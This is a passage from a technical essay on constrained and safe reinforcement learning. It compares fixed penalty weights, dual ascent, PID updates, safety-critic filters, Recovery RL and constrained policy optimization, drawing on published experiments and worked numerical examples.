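The agent chooses its actions by Q − λQ̄, so λ multiplies every error in the risk estimate Q̄. At λ = 66.7, an error of 1 percentage point changes an action's score by 0.67 points. This is tolerable when the actions differ by several points of return, but low risk limits often require a much higher λ. Suppose a careful manoeuvre lowers the return by 1 point and the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The agent chooses it only if λ exceeds 1,000. At that λ, an error of 0.1 percentage points in either action's risk estimate is enough to cancel the difference in risk between them. A risk of 0.1% measured on 1,000 runs has a standard error of that size.

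The agent picks the action with the highest score, so it favours actions whose risk it has underestimated, and these errors do not average out. Suppose a controller can choose among 21 equally good outflows, as many as in the tank task, and its risk estimates have independent errors of about 1 percentage point. At λ = 100, each score is off by about 1 point, and the highest of the 21 is on average 1.9 points too high. At λ = 10, it would be only 0.19 points too high. Q-learning copies this inflated score into the estimates for earlier states.

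A neural network that predicts a separate multiplier for each state introduces its own errors. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such a network can wrongly assign high penalties to safe regions near hazards because it generalises from one state to its neighbours. Updating the network to raise the multiplier in one state also changes it in others, so the update is no longer true dual ascent. The paper proposes a more stable training method and describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

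### A bad start

A λ that suits a trained agent can be wrong for an untrained one. Suppose an untrained robot drives around at random, with an expected return of 0.1 and a risk of 30%. At λ = 66.7, driving scores 0.1 − 20 = −19.9 and staying parked scores 0, so the robot learns to park. Slow deliveries would score 3.33, but a parked robot is unlikely to discover them. Tessler and colleagues' HalfCheetah, which stopped moving at a fixed λ of 0.1, may have had this problem.

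The 2005 sweep starts at ξ = 0, which corresponds to an infinitely high λ, so in principle it faces the same danger. Q-learning offers some protection, because the agent can keep trying other actions during training and learning about their return even when its greedy policy is to park. An agent that learns only from its current policy has less protection. The tie-break in favour of return also helps if some deliveries carry no risk.

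Starting with a low λ avoids the paralysis but causes accidents. If each round of dual ascent has 1,000 runs, the robot with three speeds drives fast for 23 rounds and falls about 2,300 times before λ is high enough. At the slow speed, it would fall about 230 times over the same rounds. These falls may not matter in a simulator.

Settings that give a good start on one task may not work on another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) says that classical and PID updates need retuning for each environment. Its method, based on active disturbance rejection control, estimates unmodelled disturbances during training and corrects λ for them. The paper claims that this makes manual tuning unnecessary.

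Sweeps over fixed penalties show how learning problems get mixed up with real trade-offs. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports three such sweeps in a grid world of patterns that grow and change, where the agent pays a penalty λ for disturbing patterns that are not part of its task. When the task was to remove patterns, the exact value of λ hardly mattered as long as it was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to nearly zero because the agents had stopped pursuing the reward. No value in between worked well, because the agents lost performance before they became any safer.

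Optimal policies could not behave like this, because a policy with a lower return and the same side effects does not maximise the weighted criterion for any λ. The agents in this range must therefore have failed to learn the best policy for their λ, and a finer search for λ would not have helped.

In a harder task, agents had to create patterns without disturbing others. The overall score was 75 times the reward, plus up to 25 for finishing early, minus 200 times the side effects. An agent that earned a reward of 0.5 with side effects of 0.2 over a full-length run would score 37.5 − 40 = −2.5. Every agent in the sweep had a negative score, so an agent that did nothing would have scored higher than all of them. In the third task, navigation, agents could take a safe route through robust patterns or a harmful one through fragile patterns. Higher penalties tended to reduce the damage, but the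 agents did not reliably learn to take the safe route at any λ.

### The measurements of Spoor and colleagues

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how λ affects learned policies. They used Circle, Goal, Button and Push, four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. In each task, a simple robot moves on a plane and incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour. For each task they trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ, ten times per value, and plotted return and cost against λ.

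The best λ for a cost limit of 25 rose with task difficulty from Circle to Goal to Button, but dropped for Push, which was considered the hardest task. Return fell when λ was above the best value for a task. No general rule for choosing λ was found from these curves.

Another result helps explain this sensitivity. Across cost limits from 10 to 200, the trained agents' return rose almost in a straight line with cost. The best λ for each limit equals the slope of this curve at that limit, so very different limits need nearly the same λ. Suppose the slope is 0.21 points per unit of cost near a cost of 10 and 0.19 near a cost of 200. The best λ for every limit in this range then lies between 0.19 and 0.21. At 0.18 the agent would exceed all of these limits, and at 0.22 it would give up most of the return.

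When λ was updated automatically by gradient steps, which are ordinary dual ascent, the agents matched the return of the best fixed λ on Circle and Goal and exceeded it on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the agent pursuing reward first and correcting its cost later, whereas an agent with a fixed λ is cautious from the start. As with Safe RLHF, the advantage probably comes from the course of training, here from avoiding a bad start, rather than from a better final λ.

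The updates were less good at keeping the agents within the limit. The table gives the best return within the limit and the share of time steps in violation after the agent first met it:

| Task | Gradient: return | Gradient: violations | PID: return | PID: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never met | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
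| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID control greatly reduced violations on Push and Circle, made little difference on Button, and failed on Goal. This is weak evidence against PID control in general, because the experiments used only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 with no derivative term. At that gain, an excess cost of 25 raises the integral part of λ by only 0.0025 per update. Reaching λ = 5, which is within the range tested on Goal, would take 2,000 updates, or 40 million time steps, so the controller may have been too slow.

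Spoor and colleagues question whether violations during training matter much, since a designer can use only the best policy found along the way. This argument is reasonable in a simulator, provided the designer retests the chosen policy on fresh runs.

The study did not correct for the scale of the rewards and lists this as one of its main limitations. Part of the variation in the best λ may therefore come from differences in reward units. The study leaves open whether rescaling the rewards would make the curves for different tasks more alike.

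These agents learned with PPO, which adjusts a policy by gradient steps, and their cost was summed over the run. Geibel and Wysotzki used Q-learning and limited the probability of a single error that ends the run. A run in the PPO agents' navigation tasks can include many costly steps, so a moderate number of runs gives a good estimate of the average cost, and the agent gains nothing by ending a run early. These results therefore don't reflect the difficulties caused by rare errors and early termination, which a designer who limits an error probability to 1% also has to deal with.

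### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

Some researchers consider tuning manageable because the user states only a limit and the algorithm finds the weight, as Geibel and Wysotzki claimed for ξ. Stooke and colleagues set their PID gains by hand to show that this was easy. On a four-legged robot task, proportional control removed most cost oscillations for K_I above 0.0001 and kept returns fairly high for K_I below 0.1. A designer could therefore set K_I wrong by a factor of several hundred and still get a good result.

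Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using constraints in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They say a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default in that case because it may be unable to produce the right solution, its coefficient takes a lot of work to tune, and it hides how strictly the designer enforces the requirement.

They illustrate the first reason with a small example. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. Replacing the limit with an added penalty c·sin x puts the minimum at π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for every c above 1, which is stricter than necessary. No coefficient gives π/6, just as no weight makes the robot drive at medium speed.

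Plain dual ascent does not converge on this example either. Ramirez and colleagues found the solution at all eight limits they tried, but only after adding a proportional term with a high enough gain. This term makes the penalty grow faster than the excess. With such a curved penalty, small changes of x can settle at a point that no straight-line penalty selects. An agent that jumps to the best policy for each λ, as the robot does, would not benefit from this.

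Their second argument rests mainly on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less and the six largest gave 75% or more, so none came within a percentage point of the target. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for dual ascent, and 15 hit the target. The five smallest failed because λ grew too slowly. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that met the requirement by the smallest margin.

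They acknowledge that a finer sweep might find a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15. A designer could probably find it in a few more runs with bisection. In another example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and bisection took seven training runs, while a constrained method can need only one. Dual ascent made each run at most about 5% slower in their timings.

The results of Spoor and colleagues support part of this argument. Gradient updates with a single step size matched or beat the best of 25 fixed values on all four tasks, with a small fraction of the computation. But after first meeting the limit, these agents still exceeded it in a fifth to nearly half of the time steps, and the agents with PID control never met it on Goal. A user whose agent never meets the limit has to work out whether the gains, the training time or the limit itself is the cause.

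Automatic methods may also depend on the sweeps they are supposed to replace. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is in use, but only up to a ceiling. To set the ceiling, the researchers first tested eight fixed values between 0.3 and 1,000 in each environment and took the largest value up to which the return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level. The ceiling is also the step size. They used the same sweep to choose a fixed λ for comparison, which was 0.3 in one environment and 1 in another.

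The classification task was also an easy test for dual ascent. The program can compute the average predicted probability precisely at every step, and this average changes smoothly with the network's parameters. An error probability of 1% has neither property. Ramirez and colleagues concede that noisy constraints make λ fluctuate, that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that the remedies add settings to tune. But they argue that a fixed penalty is subject to the same noise and adds the problem of choosing the coefficient.

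Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue instead that it is better to improve the reward with a sufficient penalty, because designing a cost function and a threshold can be as difficult as designing a reward. In a navigation task where any collision ended the run, two constrained methods with a cost limit of 0 earned high returns but crashed often. An agent that estimated its own penalty crashed far less but earned lower returns. With a limit of 0, dual ascent can only raise λ, so the Lagrangian agent's crashes suggest that λ rose too slowly to outweigh the reward. The experiment shows that setting a limit does not guarantee safety. However, the learned-penalty method does not take a limit as input, so the experiment does not show how a learned penalty could meet one such as 5%.

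The third argument of Ramirez and colleagues is that a relaxed requirement is easier to notice when it is written as a limit, and this does not depend on which method is easier to tune. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas a designer who raises a limit from 1% to 2% has to say so, and others can check whether the agent meets it. Ramirez and colleagues grant that a penalty is often the better choice for soft preferences without a clear threshold. A limit on explosions is a requirement in their sense, though checking a limit of 0.1% takes at least 3,000 test runs.

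## Methods that keep the risk estimate out of the reward

The multiplier λ converts risk into points of return, so its right value depends on how much a point is worth. Some methods avoid this conversion by comparing the risk with a threshold and using the return only to choose among the actions or policies that pass. If the tuning problems came entirely from combining risk and return in one number, these methods would not have them.

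### One decision under a threshold and under a weight

Suppose a robot can take one of two actions. The first has an expected return of 10 and a risk of 10%, and the second has an expected return of 8 and a risk of 4%. With a risk threshold of 5%, the robot takes the second action. Under the weighted criterion, the first action scores 10 − 0.10λ and the second 8 − 0.04λ, so the robot takes the second only if λ exceeds 2/0.06, or about 33.3. Measuring returns in cents instead of dollars would raise this minimum λ to about 3,333 but leave the risk threshold at 5%.

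A threshold also works when an error ends the episode early, because it rules out driving over the edge however large the penalties for the remaining steps would be. With a threshold of 7%, the agent chooses the medium speed from the three speeds with risks of 1%, 6% and 10%, which it would not do under any weight.

However, the threshold rule rejects any action whose risk is too high, no matter how large its return. If the first action had a risk of 5.1% and a return of 1,000, the robot would still take the second action, which returns 8 points. If the second action's risk also rose to 5.1%, the rule would reject both, and the robot would need another rule to choose between them.

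### Filtering actions with a safety critic

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) applies a threshold to every action. Its method, SQRL, trains a neural network called a safety critic to estimate the probability that an action will lead to an error state. The critic plays the same role as Geibel and Wysotzki's second table, Q̄, but discounts later errors.

To choose an action, the agent draws several candidates from its policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold ε. It then picks one of the rest, favouring those that are more probable under its policy. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

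Training has two phases. In the first, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. It picks actions just below the threshold, because those examples are the most useful for training the critic. In the second phase, it learns the real task with the filter in place.

The critic should learn mainly from filtered behaviour, so Srinivasan and colleagues train it on recent filtered runs. If it learned from an untrained robot's random driving, it would rate even a careful move in the middle of the platform as dangerous, because reckless moves would usually follow.

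They tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round, and it fell in about 1% of the time while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot trained to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a safety mechanism. In the third, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any of the baselines, including SAC, which rotated it better. Another baseline was a version of Geibel and Wysotzki's method with the critic's estimate scaled by a multiplier.

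The threshold also affected how much risk the agent took. At ε = 0.05 the agent went around the lava pits, and at ε = 0.2 it went between them.

SQRL still uses the multiplier, though. In the second phase, the policy's objective includes the term ν(ε − Q̄), and dual ascent adjusts ν. This term trains the policy to propose actions that the filter will accept. A badly tuned ν can slow learning, but it does not change which actions the filter accepts.

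### Handing control to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two policies. The task policy maximises only the return, and the recovery policy minimises only the critic's risk estimate. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk is within the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action. For example, if the task policy proposes driving along the ledge at an estimated risk of 15% and the threshold is 5%, the recovery policy steers the robot inward.

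The robot begins with recorded examples of violations, which people can collect under supervision. The critic and the recovery policy are trained on these examples before the task policy starts to learn. All three then continue to learn from new experience.

When the recovery policy overrides an action, the task policy's training record pairs the proposed action with what actually happened. In the example, the task policy learns that proposing the ledge in this square leads the robot inward. If the record contained the executed action instead, the task policy would learn the value of turning inward but nothing about the ledge, so it might propose the ledge indefinitely. In a test without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

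### The Recovery RL comparison of 2020

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with five earlier ones, most of which penalise risk in the objective. They ran each method ten times on each of six simulated tasks. Three were navigation problems, one was a maze that the agent saw only through images, and two required a gripper to lift one block without toppling others. In one of the block tasks, a second arm moved through the workspace. Every constraint violation ended the episode.

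The baselines used the risk in different ways:

- Reward penalty subtracted λ once for each violation. With equal discount factors, this has the same optimal policies as Geibel and Wysotzki's criterion.
- An adaptation of Tessler and colleagues' method subtracted λ times the critic's estimate at every step, which counts the same danger repeatedly.
- Lagrangian relaxation penalised the estimate in the policy's objective and adjusted λ by dual ascent.
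- Risk-sensitive policy optimization used a λ that fell steadily to 0, starting at twice the best value for Lagrangian relaxation.
- SQRL combined Lagrangian relaxation with a filter.

The threshold and the risk discount factor were first tuned for Recovery RL and then reused for the baselines, while λ was tuned separately for each task. The table shows some of the chosen values. Those for Recovery RL come from the version whose recovery policy plans with a learned model.

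| Task | λ, reward penalty | Starting λ, Lagrangian | Threshold, Recovery RL | Risk discount, Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Navigation 2 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Maze | 50 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Block | 50 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Block, moving arm | 25 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Image maze | 20 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The starting λ for Lagrangian relaxation varies by a factor of 500 and the threshold by a factor of 7. Part of this variation probably comes from the reward units. In the first two tasks, the agent loses points in proportion to its distance from the goal, which is about 50 units at the start. In the block tasks, it loses 1 point per step.

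But a user could not state these thresholds in advance as risk limits, because how early the robot reacts also depends on the discount factor. In the first task, the discount factor is 0.8, so an inevitable violation six steps away counts as 0.8⁶, or 26%, which is below the threshold of 30%. By the same calculation, the settings in the table trigger recovery only when an inevitable violation is at most two to eight steps away, depending on the setting. The designer still has to find both the threshold and the discount factor by experiment.

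Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by the ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, its ratio was 3 times that of the next best method, with three runs per method. On every simulated task except the block task with the moving arm, it succeeded about as often as the next best method or more often. Many baselines had similar numbers of successes but far more violations. In the block tasks, only the version of Recovery RL that planned with a learned model clearly beat the baselines.

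This ratio exaggerates differences between methods that rarely fail. An agent with 100 successes scores 101 if it has no violations and 20.2 if it has four. Tuning the threshold for Recovery RL first may also have favoured that method. The other safety methods started with recorded violations, but the reward-penalty baseline, which is closest to the weighted criterion, did not. Thananjeyan and colleagues included this baseline because it was simple and worked surprisingly well.

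In a separate test of tuning on the block task, the three baselines tested were fairly sensitive to λ, while Recovery RL had few violations over a range of thresholds as long as the risk discount factor stayed the same.

### Constrained policy optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) apply the limit to each policy update instead of filtering single actions. Their method, CPO, uses recent runs to estimate how a small change in the policy's parameters would affect return and cost. It then looks for the change that raises the return most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one.

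Suppose the policy has two parameters, x₁ and x₂. Raising either by 1 unit increases the return by 1 point. Raising x₂ by 1 unit also increases the risk by 10 percentage points. The risk is 4%, the risk limit is 5%, and no update may be longer than 0.2 units. (CPO measures this length by how much the action probabilities change.) Without the risk limit, the best update would raise both parameters by 0.141 and bring the risk to 5.4%. The risk limit allows x₂ to rise by only 0.1, so the best permitted update raises x₁ by 0.173 and x₂ by 0.1. The return increases by 0.273 points instead of 0.283. At the next update the risk is already 5%, so only x₁ rises.

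Errors in the estimates can still produce a policy that exceeds the limit. If the risk in the example were 8%, no permitted update could bring it back to 5%. CPO would then ignore the return and lower the risk as fast as possible, here to 6%. A final check shortens any update whose risk, estimated from the sampled runs, is too high.

The update still combines return and risk, following the direction g − νb, where g is the gradient of the return, b is the gradient of the cost and ν is a multiplier. In the example, ν is about 4.2 in the first update and 10 in the second. CPO computes ν from scratch each time, so ν needs no starting value or step size, and multiplying all rewards by 100 would automatically multiply ν by 100 too. The trouble with λ therefore comes largely from having to set it in advance or adjust it slowly, and less from combining risk and return.

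Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the change in the policy and ε_C is the largest average change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.01, the bound is about 14. This says nothing about a risk, which can never exceed 1.

In practice the method did much better than this bound suggests. In one task, simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrower safe area. In another, they collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all experiments, while dual ascent often overshot or undershot it. Fixed penalties were harder to set. For the four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty coefficient of 1 led to very high costs, and a coefficient of 5 led to a policy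 that never earned any reward.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons disagree about which method is best. In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier automatically, was safe most often and was the only baseline to meet all cost limits on Levels 2 and 3. But *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that PPO-Lagrangian often collapsed on Safety Gymnasium tasks, with poor reward, poor safety or both. CPO was safer on some of the harder tasks, though often with very low rewards. No method came close to perfect safety on these tasks. Different standards may explain part of the disagreement, since *CRAX* counted an agent as safe if its cost stayed below 25, while *SB-TRPO* targets hard constraints.

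In *RECREG* (2026), Q-learning with a penalty λ met the required probability of safety on three of four tasks. On two of these, it was safe with a probability of 99.8% and earned nearly the maximum return, while ordinary Q-learning was safe in only 37% of runs on one and in none on the other. The fourth task required a 99% probability of safety. Q-learning fell just short both with and without the penalty, but the penalty lowered the average return from 0.99 to 0.41. A weight can therefore still work well on a small task, but it can also reduce the return without making the agent safer.

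A hard override has a clearer advantage when the program can reliably check an action's immediate consequences. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an agent controls a simulated machine and decides how long to wait between measurements. One version overrode any action that failed a one-step-ahead safety check, so it had no violations by construction. Another used the same check to penalise the reward, and dual ascent adjusted the penalty's weight λ. On a simulated quadrotor, the penalised version's best saved policy had up to 35.4% violations, and its final policy had 59.35%.

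Some comparisons still use penalties that were not tuned to the task. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses λ = 1 and λ = 1,000 as baselines. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the largest multiplier that preserved most of the return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two others. A method that beats penalties of 1 and 1,000 therefore might not beat a well-chosen penalty.

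### Relying on the risk estimate

A filter depends on an accurate risk estimate. If the estimate for the action with a true risk of 4% has a typical error of 2 percentage points, a 5% threshold wrongly rejects that action about 31% of the time.

Recovery RL performed much worse when its critic and recovery policy had no recorded violations to start from. The record for the block task contained 363 violations in 20,000 steps, though 1,000 steps were enough for good performance. The record for the image maze contained 3,466 violations in 20,000 steps. The method therefore moves many of the accidents to an earlier, supervised stage.

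Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was in control at each violation. In the block task without the moving arm, it was in control at over 95% of violations, so the critic had usually detected the danger. The recovery policy still could not prevent these violations, sometimes because the critic detected the danger too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control at any violation, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

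Researchers are still working on the critic. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a critic that predicts future events with a learned world model, and compares it with Recovery RL's critic. *SEVI* (2026) keeps the task learner and the recovery policy the same across methods to isolate the effects of the critic and the rule for switching control.

Another response is to relax the filter where the critic is uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains several critics and allows a larger breach of the limit where they disagree. This keeps the filter from blocking every action in unfamiliar states, but it also makes the filter weakest in those states. A coefficient λₛ sets the penalty for each breach, so the designer must again choose a weight.

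### A limit at each step and a limit on the run

A threshold on each action can allow a much higher risk over a whole run. Suppose the critic has learned from runs in which the robot turns inward after one step along the ledge. It then estimates the risk of one more step at 2%, so a 5% threshold allows the step. If the robot takes ten such steps, its total risk is 18.3%.

Once the critic has learned from these longer runs, the filter blocks the route, and the robot can switch back and forth like Lee and colleagues' agent with a hard limit.

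An exact, undiscounted critic that estimates the risk of the filtered policy itself would avoid this problem, because its estimate for the first action would cover the rest of the run. The rule would then be stricter than a limit on the whole run. A limit of 5% at the start allows a policy that has a 4% chance of reaching a state with a risk of 50%. Under a 5% threshold at each step, that state counts as an emergency, even if the robot has no safer action there.

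Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the discounted probability of failure below ε. They assume that the critic is perfect and that any action that can lead directly to an error state does so with a probability above ε. The ledge robot violates the second assumption when ε is 5%, because its chance of slipping is 2%.

### What an agent learns behind a filter

A task policy trained behind a filter may never learn to avoid danger itself. Suppose the policy proposes driving the robot over the edge, the filter turns the robot inward, and the inward route earns as much reward as any other. Nothing in the reward then discourages the proposal, so the robot will drive over the edge if someone later removes the filter.

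One remedy is to penalize the agent for proposals that the system has to correct. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) does this in simulated factory scheduling, where the program reduces impossible production orders to feasible ones and adds a penalty for the difference. The designer must then choose the size of the penalty.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, show that the task policy can be trained without accounting for the filter and still lose no return, provided the same filter stays in place after training. Their "perfect" filter changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. This makes every filtered policy safe and leaves policies that are already safe unchanged, so the best return behind the filter equals the best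 return of any safe policy. In their tests on Safety Gymnasium, the filtered agents had no violations during training and earned at least as much as the unfiltered baselines.

The theorem requires failures to have exactly zero probability, so it does not cover a user who accepts a small risk. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, the agent can slip in any direction on any move, so a series of slips could take it from any square to an error state unless it reaches a goal first. The perfect filter would therefore have no safe action to allow outside the goals, although Geibel and Wysotzki's search found a policy that keeps the risk within 13% from every square.
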